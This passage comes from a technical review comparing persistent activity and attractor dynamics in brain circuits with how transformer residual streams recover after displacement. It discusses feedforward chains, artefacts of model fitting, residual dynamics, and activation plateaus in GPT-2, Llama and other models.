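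Two further results suggest that the thalamus supplies more than background excitation. *Revisiting the “Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery”* summarises an experiment in which Sauerbrei and colleagues stimulated the ends of thalamic fibres in the cortex at different rates. Four pulses a second disturbed the paw's path, ten made the paw oscillate as if in a tremor, and forty almost stopped it. A loss of excitation is a less plausible explanation for these effects, because the stimulation added input. They also recorded from both regions at once and found that thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex each helped to predict how cortical activity would change next. The cortex therefore contributes to the pattern, but its state alone does not determine how its activity changes.

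More recent studies support a role for input but differ on its source. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates. In these networks, outside input accounted for the abrupt changes of state during a reach. Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex*, cut the nerves that carry sensation from the forelimb in mice. The mice could still reach, though more slowly, and the changes in cortical state came from within the brain. Sensation from the limb therefore cannot be the only important input, but input could still come from elsewhere in the brain, including the thalamus.

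### Memory without feedback

Activity that persists after the input ends distinguished the bistable rule from the driven one, and it is the observation that most strongly suggests positive feedback. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (Goldman, 2009) shows that a circuit can also sustain activity by passing it along a chain.

A simple example has four cells in a row. At each step, every cell keeps half its activity and adds half the activity of the cell before it, so the rule for cell k is xₖ′ = 0.5xₖ + 0.5xₖ₋₁. No cell sends activity backwards. A pulse sets the first cell to 1, and after that there is no input.

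| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A downstream cell that adds up all four receives a steady signal for three steps, while the activity of a single cell would have fallen to 0.13. If a second pulse arrives during that time, the total rises to 2, so the chain also integrates its input. Goldman's earlier abstract, *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator* (2007), gives the duration as roughly Nτ, where N is the number of stages and τ is the time constant of each. A chain of 100 cells with the rule above would keep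 99% of the pulse for 170 steps but only about 2% by step 230.

The chain's total activity stays constant while the activity of its individual cells keeps changing, so its only steady state is silence. Recording the cells in order would make this obvious, because each one peaks later than the one before. In a real circuit, though, each neuron may take part in several stages at once, and Goldman warns that its responses may then be hard to recognise as part of a chain.

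The wiring can be misleading too, because Goldman's result extends to recurrent networks that function in a feedforward way. Suppose an excitatory cell E sends +1 to itself and to an inhibitory cell I, while I sends −1 to both. The circuit has loops, but when E and I are equally active, their effects cancel. When E is more active, the difference drives both cells equally. Activity therefore passes from the pattern "E minus I" to the pattern "E plus I" and then dies out, as it would in a two-stage feedforward chain.

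An experimenter who can wait longer than Nτ can identify a chain that way, but pushing the circuit at different points is a more practical test. Adding 1 to the first cell in the table raises the total for many steps. Adding 1 to the fourth cell raises the total by the same amount at first, but the effect halves at every step. In a line attractor, two pushes that move the state equally far along the line have effects that last equally long.

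Any layered network is a chain of this kind. A signal takes time to cross it, so some layer carries the signal throughout that time, even if no layer can hold it. Layers can also remove noise from the signal as it passes. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (Toyoizumi, 2012) studied a network in which each layer drives the next and the neurons' responses saturate. Saturation made the memory much more tolerant of noise. It also let N neurons hold I bits per time step for a time proportional to (N/I)/log(N/I), where an earlier proposal had given √N. For 10,000 neurons and one bit per step, ignoring constants, that is about 1,090 steps instead of 100.

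This can resemble recovery. Suppose each layer's activity is tanh(2x), where x is the activity of the previous layer. A weak signal of 0.20 then becomes 0.38 in the next layer, followed by 0.64, 0.86 and 0.94. The bistable system produces the same numbers, but here each one belongs to a different group of cells. From layer to layer, the signal returns to a standard value and stays there, even though any single layer responds only briefly and then goes silent. Anyone who claims persistence in a layered network therefore has to specify whether a state lasts in time or a value is copied from layer to layer.

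### Attractors that exist only in the fitted model

Nair and colleagues' first evidence for a line attractor in the hypothalamus came from a fitted model with one very slow dimension. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether such a model can distinguish a line attractor from a chain. They simulated one circuit of each type on the same integration task, recorded 5% of the neurons, and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording.

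Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor. Qian and colleagues used the same score as the hypothalamus studies. Nair and colleagues had treated scores above 1 as a sign of a line attractor, and both models scored above 6, which means one dimension was more than 64 times as slow as the next. A pure chain would score 0 because all its time constants are the same.

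If the signal in each variable decays within a time τ, a chain of five variables can hold a signal for only about 5τ. A model this small can reproduce a longer memory only if one variable has enough feedback to sustain its own value.

Qian and colleagues analyse this effect exactly for circuits driven by random noise. The true circuit follows τ dz/dt = −z + Bz + noise, where z lists the activity of all the neurons and B their connections. With unlimited recording time, the estimated connections among the recorded neurons are

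Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

Here P selects the recorded neurons, S is the covariance matrix (how strongly each pair of neurons varies together), I is the identity matrix and ρ is a penalty on large connections. If the experimenter records every neuron and ρ is close to zero, the formula returns the true B.

When only the last neuron of a chain is recorded and there is no penalty, the formula reduces to the covariance between that neuron and the one before it, divided by the last neuron's variance. In a chain of two, the covariance is 1 and the variance is 3 in suitable units, so the estimated strength of the last neuron's connection to itself is 1/3, when the true strength is 0. The error is larger in longer chains.

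| Neurons in the chain | Estimated self-connection | Apparent time constant | True time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | τ | τ |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5τ | τ |
| 4 | 0.54 | 2.2τ | τ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11τ | τ |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 36τ | τ |

Input from the unrecorded neurons becomes slow as it passes down the chain, and this slowness appears in the model as the recorded neuron's own persistence. Qian and colleagues prove that the same happens with any fixed number of recorded neurons. As the chain grows, the estimate approaches a short chain whose first recorded neuron has a self-connection of 1, which makes the estimated network a line attractor.

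Recording only a small fraction of the neurons is much less misleading when the circuit really is a line attractor. Qian and colleagues show that, for circuits with symmetric connections, partial recording never makes the slowest time constant look longer than it is, and a good line attractor still looks like one. An experimenter should therefore expect to find a slow dimension in the fitted model both for a real line attractor and for a circuit that only looks like one when partly recorded.

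More flexible models don't solve the problem. When Qian and colleagues gave the neurons saturating responses, the fitted models could contain stable states and repeating cycles that the true circuit lacked. With recordings from 5% or 10% of the neurons, all four common fitting methods they tried produced false cycles. Adding hidden units to stand in for the missing neurons did not remove the effect. Researchers usually choose the smallest model that explains most of the variance, which makes false attractors more likely because small models need attractors to produce long memories.

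A fitted model of this kind can mimic persistence, and its diagram of arrows pointing towards a line can mimic recovery, even if nobody has pushed the real circuit. Comparing real and predicted responses to a push exposes the error. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) gives an example from a simulated zebrafish circuit whose true wiring was known. In one high-scoring model, feedback within a population of cells replaced the input that this population actually received from another population. When the researchers pushed the model to an extreme state and let it relax, it oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate. When they gave a second model information about which connections existed between the two populations, but not how strong they were, it followed the true circuit closely.

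Qian and colleagues do not settle how precisely an experimenter must target a perturbation to tell a line attractor from a chain. This matters for Vinograd and colleagues' experiment in the hypothalamus, where the effects of pulses to one set of neurons added up and the effects of pulses to another faded. A chain could produce the same result if the first set belonged to its early stages and the second to its last. Five stages would be enough to hold a signal for about 100 seconds if the connections act over 20 seconds, as in the simulations that matched the data. The measured coupling is evidence against this kind of chain, because early stages should excite later ones, and the slow neurons hardly affected the fast ones. A chain of only slow neurons remains possible. Stimulating different subsets of them and comparing how long the effects last would test for it.

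### Separating shared input from internal dynamics

Input can also make activity diverge as if it had passed a saddle point. If an animal must choose left or right, and another region sends +0.5 on left trials and −0.5 on right trials, the driven rule separates the two groups of trials and keeps them apart, just as the bistable rule does.

A method called residual dynamics compares trials within one group. The researcher averages the activity over all trials with the same task condition and choice, then subtracts this average from each trial. What remains at time t is the trial's residual, r(t). If every trial in the group receives the same input, the subtraction removes it, and the residuals follow

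r(t+1) ≈ A(t)r(t) + noise

where the matrix A(t) describes how the circuit itself shrinks, stretches or rotates small deviations at that moment. A push from an experimenter would do the same job, but this method uses the deviations that occur naturally.

For example, suppose two left trials start at 0.10 and 0.14. The table shows the distance between them under each rule.

| Step | Driven rule, u = +0.5 | Bistable rule |
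|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The driven rule halves the distance whatever the input is. The bistable rule first increases the distance, because the state between the two attractors repels nearby states, and reduces it only near one of them. The rules differ early in the decision, so a researcher who looked only at the end would see deviations shrink under both.

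The method's developers simulated circuits with a saddle point, a line attractor or a single stable point, all under strong input. The overall flow of activity was almost the same in all three, with similarities between 0.94 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. For the residuals, the similarities were only 0.02 to 0.58.

Measurement noise can bias estimates of A(t), making deviations seem to fade too quickly. If the true factor is 0.9 and the noise variance is half the variance of the real deviations, an ordinary regression of r(t+1) on r(t) gives 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The method therefore first predicts r(t) from earlier residuals, which removes measurement noise that is independent from one moment to the next, and then regresses r(t+1) on this prediction.

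The researchers applied the method to prefrontal cortex in two monkeys that judged the direction of a moving pattern and reported it with an eye movement. Deviations faded faster at some points in the trial than at others, but the dynamics were stable throughout. This is evidence against a saddle point in the recorded area that would push the two choices apart, at least in the states that the trials visited. The average activity rotated strongly during the eye movements, which the researchers attribute to input from upstream areas.

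The method's main assumption is that any trial-to-trial variation in the input is brief. Suppose the recorded area has no memory and only copies an upstream area, where deviations shrink to 0.9 of their size at each step. The recorded residuals will shrink at the same rate, and the method will wrongly attribute the upstream area's memory to the recorded area. Just after such an input begins, the estimate can even suggest that a stable circuit is unstable. In these simulations, slowly varying input makes deviations seem to last longer, so the finding of stability in prefrontal cortex is more secure than a finding of persistence or divergence would have been.

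The method also requires deviations small enough for a linear rule to describe. It needs many repeats of the same trial, which Qian and colleagues point out are often unavailable when animals behave naturally. It cannot locate the circuit's resting states, because their positions depend on the input that the subtraction removed.

In simulations of two connected areas, swapping their dynamics left the estimate for the recorded area unchanged, so residuals from one area cannot show where the dynamics arise. Pushing each area while recording both can help locate them. When the connection ran one way, a push to the upstream area spread downstream, but a push to the downstream area died out without spreading upstream. When the areas formed a loop, a push to either one spread to the other.

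## Recovery across layers after the residual stream is displaced

Changing a transformer's residual stream at one layer is the counterpart of perturbing a brain circuit. Researchers run the same text with and without this change and compare the two runs in later layers. The comparison is cleaner than in an animal because an undisturbed run repeats exactly apart from rounding, so any other difference comes from the change. Three studies report that the difference shrinks from layer to layer, but it can shrink, or seem to, without an attractor.

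### Moving the last token in Llama 3.1

Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at two points in each of its 32 layers for 1,000 passages of text. They pooled these vectors and computed the first two principal components, the two directions along which the vectors varied most. They then laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane of those directions and moved the last token's activation to each grid point. For this step they used a single control sentence, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

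When the residual stream was displaced at layer 7, 15 or 23, it returned close to the path of the undisturbed run. Displacements at layer 0 produced highly variable paths that often ended far from it, and displacements at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Layer 31 is the last layer, counting from 0, so almost no processing remained to undo the displacement. The failure to recover at layer 0 is more informative. If every layer pulled the stream towards one path, the stream should have had the best chance of recovering from the earliest displacement, because it had the most layers left to pass through.

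Fernando and Guitchounts cautiously call the dynamics "attractor-like" and describe the return as "akin to a pseudo-attractor". They place the effect in the lower layers, which fits their results only loosely, since layer 0 recovered badly and layers 15 and 23 recovered well. They warn that moving activations around a plane may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another text. A preliminary analysis of a second model, Gemma 2, gave similar results, but they did not show the data.

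Testing only one sentence also makes the return harder to interpret. The 1,000 passages followed a consistent path through the plane, so a displaced stream could approach that shared path without recovering anything specific to the sentence.

### Smaller displacements

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. To make a vector for "betrayal", for example, they averaged the activations for 20 sentences about betrayal and subtracted the average for 20 contrasting sentences. They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it at one layer.

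They then compared the disturbed and undisturbed streams. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, returned towards 1 over the following layers. The difference between the streams along the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, displaced an even smaller part of the stream. Guda set aside the direction that represents the model's predicted next token and, of the remaining directions, found the roughly four along which a set of short questions differed most. The streams had several thousand dimensions. About an eighth of the way through the network, Guda randomly rotated the part of the vector that lay within those four or so directions, which changed its direction but not its length.

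The rotation turned this part by an average of 102° across ten models. By the second-to-last layer, the angle had fallen to between 0.19° and 1.72° in the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, recovered less, with angles of 1.76° to 4.70°. With more varied prompts, one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, was still 30° off.

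### Layers that oppose the previous layer

Interactions between neighbouring layers could produce some of this recovery. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that each layer partly counteracts the one before it in five of seven model families. The vectors that adjacent layers add to the stream have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart show no such opposition. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It is absent at the start of training and develops during pretraining.

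Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds directly to the previous one by multiplying a layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to the output grew almost linearly as they amplified it. When they removed the output, the next layer tended to add something in the missing direction, especially early in the network. The next layer therefore counteracts both an excess and a shortage, as a restoring force would. This response begins to weaken once the output exceeds twice its normal size.

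They also computed the next layer's Jacobian. If the layer's response to a small displacement Δ is λΔ, the stream carries (1 + λ)Δ afterwards, because the layer adds its response to the stream. They looked at the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The values of λ for these directions clustered around −1, where a displacement disappears, and 0.5, where it grows by half. A single layer therefore contracts along some directions and expands along others, like the map around a saddle point.

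About 3,000 of the 4,096 values were negative, but this does not show that most displacements shrink. Patrawala and colleagues used a symmetrised Jacobian, the average of the matrix and its transpose, which captures only the part of the response that lies along the displacement itself. Suppose a layer responds to the displacement (1, 0) by adding (−1, 1), and to (0, 1) by adding (−1, −1). Then (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0), so the layer rotates every displacement by a right angle and shrinks none of them. Both values of λ in the symmetrised matrix are still −1, the same as if the layer had cancelled every displacement completely.

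### Growth of the stream

Cosine similarity can return towards 1 even if the displacement stays the same size. The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so a fixed displacement becomes smaller relative to the stream. If a displacement of length d is at right angles to an undisturbed stream of length r, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams is r/√(r² + d²). The table compares a stream that grows while its displacement stays fixed with a stream of fixed length whose displacement shrinks.

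| Growing stream: length, displacement | Recovering stream: length, displacement | Cosine similarity in both |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 10, 5 | 0.894 |
| 20, 5 | 10, 2.5 | 0.970 |
| 50, 5 | 10, 1 | 0.995 |
| 100, 5 | 10, 0.5 | 0.999 |

The residual stream grows enough in real models for this to matter. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL. Over that model's 48 layers, the stream would become about eight times as long, which would raise the cosine similarity from 0.894 to 0.998 without any correction. The post's preferred explanation is that a model can more easily overshadow old content, by adding slightly larger new content, than cancel it.

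Growth of the residual stream could therefore explain the return in cosine similarity that Hahami and colleagues observed, but not the decay along the injected direction, because they measured that decay as a distance, which does not depend on the stream's length. They also tracked ρ, the ratio of the disturbed stream's length to the undisturbed stream's. If the cosine similarity is c and the undisturbed stream has length r, the full displacement has length r√(1 + ρ² − 2ρc). Calculating this length at each layer would show whether the whole displacement shrank or only the part along the injected direction.

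Guda's angles are harder to explain by growth. In a model with 32 layers, the rotation happens about 26 layers before the second-to-last layer, so growth of 4.5% per layer would make the rotated part just over three times as long. If the layers added new content in the part's pre-rotation direction and didn't change the displacement, the angle would fall from 102° to only about 27°. To reach 1.72° this way, the part would have to grow about 34-fold, and to reach 0.19°, nearly 300-fold. Something probably corrected the rotation, but growth along a few directions can be much faster than average, so the lengths along those directions would be worth checking.

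The mean squared error that Fernando and Guitchounts used is also a distance, so growth of the stream would not reduce it.

A shrinking angle may be meaningful even when the stream's growth causes it. A transformer rescales the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP step, so a displacement's relative size largely determines its effect on later layers. Guda found that halving almost the entire vector at an early layer, without changing its direction, barely altered the next-token prediction. A displacement that has become small relative to the stream may therefore have lost most of its influence. But growth reduces the relative size of all earlier content, including content that nobody disturbed, so this loss of influence is not evidence of a pull towards a particular state.

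Growth of the residual stream may also help explain why injections in later layers had little effect in the experiments by Hahami and colleagues. If the stream grows between layers 2 and 20, a vector of strength 5 is a smaller fraction of it at layer 20. Hahami and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to recovery, but recovery seems likely to weaken a late injection less, since it has fewer layers in which to fade. They also point out that a late injection leaves fewer layers to turn the signal into an answer.

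### Attention to undisturbed positions

Attention can also recover the original signal from positions the researchers did not disturb, much as the input u restores the state in the driven rule.

In the grid experiment, the vector that replaced the last token's activation contained nothing specific to the control sentence, because the grid points came from the pooled passages. It had new values along the two plotted directions and the average values along all the others. After the replacement, any information about the sentence had to reach the last position through attention to earlier positions.

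Suppose we repeat the experiment with two prompts that differ only in their last token, one ending in a full stop and the other in an exclamation mark. Each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the earlier positions are identical in both runs. Once we move the last position to the same grid point in both, the runs are identical from then on, so they cannot both return to their original paths. The recovery that Fernando and Guitchounts saw must therefore combine what attention supplied from the earlier tokens with processing that the layers apply to any text.

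Hahami and colleagues left most positions undisturbed in their sentence experiments, so attention could have restored the original signal there too. Guda rotated only about four of the vector's thousands of dimensions, so later layers could also recompute the rotated part from the rest of the vector at the same position.

The results of Guda's other disturbances support this. Rotating the four or so directions changed the next-token probabilities by 0.052 nats on average (0 means no change). Scrambling nearly all the remaining dimensions, while preserving their overall length, changed the probabilities by 2.8 nats. In a separate test, the same kind of scrambling left only 6% of generated texts unchanged. The network could repair a small part of the vector from the rest, but it usually did not return to its original output when the rest was scrambled.

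None of these three experiments shows how much recovery would remain without the undisturbed context. Testing that requires removing or replacing the context as well, as some later studies of error correction do.

### Displacement outside the measured directions

A plot of two components shows only two of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream. Suppose a displacement has length 3 inside the plotted plane and length 10 outside it. If only the part inside the plane disappears, the plot shows full recovery, but the total length falls only from 10.4 to 10. In the grid experiment, moving the stream to the control sentence's own coordinates would have looked like no displacement, although it would have replaced everything outside the plane with an average. Fernando and Guitchounts found that variation is spread over more dimensions in early layers than in later ones, so two components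 describe the early layers less completely.

Experiments with injected steering vectors provide direct evidence that some displacements have lasting effects. Hahami and colleagues gave the model ten sentences, added a vector at the positions of one of them and asked which sentence had received it. When they injected at layer 2 with strength 5, the model chose the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If the stream had fully returned to its undisturbed course at every position, the model's answer would have been the same whichever sentence received the vector.

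In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer just after the injection increased their attention most to the correct sentence. The researchers also decoded a prediction from the stream at the last position at each layer. It was right 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% by layer 20. In these experiments, the effect of the injection spread to another position and became easier to decode there, even though the stream recovered along the injected direction.

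Guda also excludes the last layer from the recovery figures because the model's output step inflates all disturbances there. In Mistral 7B, the rotated part was 0.59° from its original direction at the second-to-last layer but 39.48° away at the last. A deterministic model cannot recreate a difference that has completely disappeared, so some of the displacement must have survived in the measured directions or elsewhere, and the last layer magnified it or moved it back into those directions.

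A displacement can also grow. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, weakened one token's vector by 5% at the input to Gemma-2-2B. The text was 64 random tokens repeated once, so the model could predict the second half from the first. Luick measured the effect 63 positions later, where the model needs the disturbed token to predict the next one.

The difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams at that later token increased through the layers, both in length and as an angle, so it grew faster than the stream itself. It was also nearly at right angles to the stream, as in the table above. Cosine similarity is a poor measure of such differences when they are small, because its distance from 1 depends on the square of their relative size. A difference equal to 5% of the stream's length lowers it by only about 0.001. Although random tokens are unlike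 ordinary text, and Luick chose a pair of positions between which the model needs to pass information, the result is a counterexample to the idea that layers suppress small disturbances in general.

### Recovery within a few dozen layers

The decay along the injected direction and the return of the rotated parts are good evidence that later layers reduce some displacements, at least when the surrounding text is intact, so growth and hidden directions do not explain all of the recovery. This is contraction over a limited number of steps, and it could be useful in itself, for example by making a model less sensitive to small errors in its early layers. Recovery from very small changes could have a simpler cause if real activations sit on plateaus, where such changes barely affect the later layers' response.

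A series of different layers can bring two runs closer together without having a resting state. Suppose the input u in the driven rule alternates between +1 and −1, as if each layer had its own rule. Two runs that start 8 units apart are only 0.125 apart after six steps, but neither comes to rest, because each step moves the state towards a different point from the last. A plot of the disturbed run against the undisturbed one would show rapid recovery, even though the runs are converging on a shared path rather than a fixed state. Fernando and Guitchounts based the arrows in their plots on the 12 half-layers after each move, which is six layers, the same as the number of steps in this example.

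The number of remaining layers matters too. Displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 left 25, 17 and 9 layers for recovery. Researchers could watch activity in the hypothalamus for minutes after perturbing it to see whether it drifted, but they cannot run Llama past its last layer. In another experiment, Guda applied rotations about 70% of the way through the network, partly to leave fewer layers for recovery, and 64% of the outputs changed at the first generated token. That experiment rotated 12 directions and used different prompts, so depth may not be the only reason for the changes.

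A system with a single destination for each text would also recover to one path. Evidence from the mouse premotor cortex is stronger because a brief disturbance sometimes sent activity to the other endpoint, where it stayed. The closest parallel in Llama is that some displacements at layer 0 led to paths that ended far from the original, but those paths scattered widely instead of gathering at a second destination. As in a looped transformer, evidence for two attractors would require runs on the same text that start at different points and converge on two separate paths.

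## Flat regions around real activations

An activation plateau is a region in which disturbing an activation barely affects later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus in GPT-2 small. They ran ten-token passages of web text through the model, took the last token's 768-dimensional residual vector after the first layer, and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a large disturbance that moves the tip of the vector by 68% of the vector's length.

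Heimersheim and Mendel then started from random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the output began to change immediately. The later layers are therefore insensitive only near activations that text produces. They cautioned that this might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike any it was trained on.

Part of the flatness comes from the main measure, KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so it starts flat even if nothing corrects the disturbance. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a disturbance moves the difference between their scores steadily from +4 to −4. A quarter of the way along, the KL divergence has reached only 2% of its final value, and halfway along it has reached 16%. *Evaluating Synthetic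 Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar step-like curve for disturbances to the final layer, which no later layers could correct.

The straight-line distance between disturbed and undisturbed activations in a late layer avoids this problem, and Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus with that measure too. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the distance still grows on these plateaus, at a roughly constant rate, before it jumps at the edge. The disturbance therefore does not vanish on a plateau, though the response is weak compared with the jump.

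### Regions that sharpen during training

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved between two real activations instead of in random directions. They took the last-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the last layer's activation moved from its value at α = 0.

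In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues paired two versions of a sentence about a house, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in". The output stayed near its starting point, jumped, and then stayed near its new position. With "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They interpret the jump as crossing a boundary between two stable regions, and the steady change as movement within a single region.

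They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce the regions. The curves were medians, so they could steepen because more pairs have a jump or because the jumps get sharper. A two-dimensional map of activations in OLMo-7B was a smooth gradient early in training and later had distinct patches with increasingly sharp borders, so sharper boundaries are at least part of the reason.

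Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, except Gemma. Later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether synthetic activations built from components like those of real activations would also have plateaus. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In one set of synthetic activations, they replaced each direction in a real activation with another that was active about equally often. In a second set, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest direction and the others.

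Giglemiani and colleagues pushed each kind of activation towards random vectors and recorded how far it had to move to shift the last layer's activation by 20 units. Real activations had the flattest surroundings. The surroundings of synthetic activations with matched angles were about as flat as those of random vectors, and those of the simpler synthetic activations were less flat. When they rebuilt each real activation from its own dictionary directions, the plateaus remained, so errors in the autoencoder do not explain the difference. A plateau depends on which directions occur together. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also reports a geometric difference between natural activations and statistically similar synthetic ones.

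### Moving between two final tokens

In 2025, researchers traced the origin of plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the last token. For each pair, they recorded the last token's activation early in the network and moved from one activation to the other in small steps, rotating the vector and changing its length evenly. They patched each intermediate vector into the model and recorded the resulting activation x further on. If A and B are now the later activations that the two original prompts produce, the relative distance is

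d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

which is 0 at A and 1 at B. A state 2 units from A and 8 units from B, for example, has d = 0.2. For some pairs, d rose at a nearly constant rate. For others, it stayed near 0 for much of the way, then jumped and stayed near 1.

Unlike the Llama experiments, this design rules out attention to undisturbed tokens as the explanation. The earlier tokens are the same for both prompts, so they cannot bias the result toward A on one side of the boundary and toward B on the other. The separation must come from how the layers process the last position's own vector.

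The researchers varied the number of layers that the intermediate vectors passed through. When they recorded at later layers, the plateaus were flatter and the boundary was sharper. Patching the vectors in at an earlier layer while recording at the last one had the same effect. They also fixed the number of layers between patching and recording and moved both points along the network. Plateaus still formed late in the model, although early layers sharpened them more than late layers did.

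To find out which part of a layer produced the plateaus, they froze one component at a time. They first replaced the attention output at every layer with its average over all the interpolation steps, so that it stayed constant along the path, and the plateaus hardly changed. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared. The rescaling step before each MLP does not seem to be necessary for the plateaus, since a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without it gave almost the same curves. The MLPs' Jacobians were largest at the boundary, so the MLPs responded strongly to small changes there and weakly on the plateaus.

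Attention could also have produced plateaus, because the softmax that converts its match scores into weights saturates: once one score is far above the rest, raising it further changes almost nothing. Attention contributed little for the prompts and model tested, but it could contribute more for others. We also cannot tell from this result how much attention restores when the earlier tokens identify the original text, as they did in the Llama grid experiment.

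### Error correction or correct behaviour

Heimersheim and Mendel had a theoretical reason to expect plateaus. Many researchers think that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, called a feature, and that it has more features than dimensions. Under this arrangement, called superposition, the directions must overlap slightly. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so a feature of strength 10 would add about 0.4 of spurious activity along another. These errors would accumulate over the layers unless the model suppressed small feature values and kept large ones. A random disturbance consists mostly of small changes to many features, so the same mechanism would remove it and create a plateau.

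In the comments on the report, a reader objected that two simpler assumptions, neither involving superposition, predict the same results. The first is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text, where many slightly different inputs call for nearly the same output. For example, a test question should get the same answer whichever worked examples precede it. A model that does this must be insensitive to small changes around real activations, but nothing in its training requires this around vectors that text never produces. The second assumption is that the model reads information along particular directions. A random push in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any one of these directions, so it changes each reading only slightly.

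Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether the model used superposition, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the model stays insensitive to disturbances. When he disturbed the model near its end, the difference in sensitivity between directions disappeared. This suggested that the intermediate layers were involved, and that the conversion to probabilities wasn't the only thing hiding the disturbance. He therefore thought that explaining the results still required some kind of error correction, perhaps as simple as neurons that respond only above a threshold.

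The objection and the reply are compatible because one concerns why training would favour plateaus and the other concerns how layers produce them. The later finding that MLPs are insensitive on plateaus is part of the mechanism Heimersheim asked for. These explanations don't require the layers to return an activation to a particular state.

The report's second result has held up less well. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving a real activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector. They took this as support for error correction, since the difference between two real activations should be concentrated in relatively few features. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the direction from an activation x to a target t is t − x, so each step removes some of x as well as adding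 some of t. The removal might account for much of the effect.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two activations unrelated to x. They perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small and averaged the results over about 2 million tokens. The new directions changed the output less than the old ones, and the gap between real and random directions almost vanished. Heimersheim added a note to the original report that this effect might largely explain the earlier result. He doubted the finding about sensitive directions but not the plateaus, because the evidence for those comes from comparing starting points.

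The size of the flaw depends on where and how one measures. In Lee's post about the same experiments, removing the subtraction made little difference at layer 2 when he measured distance in a late layer instead of KL divergence.

### Single features and mixtures of features

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared a push along one candidate feature with a push divided between two. If layers suppress small feature values, which the researchers call feature-specific error correction, the divided push should have less effect because each part is more likely to be small enough to suppress.

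They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. All rotations by the same angle keep the same share of the original activation, so the subtraction problem cannot bias comparisons between directions. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the later activation by more than a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest effect the weaker direction could produce.

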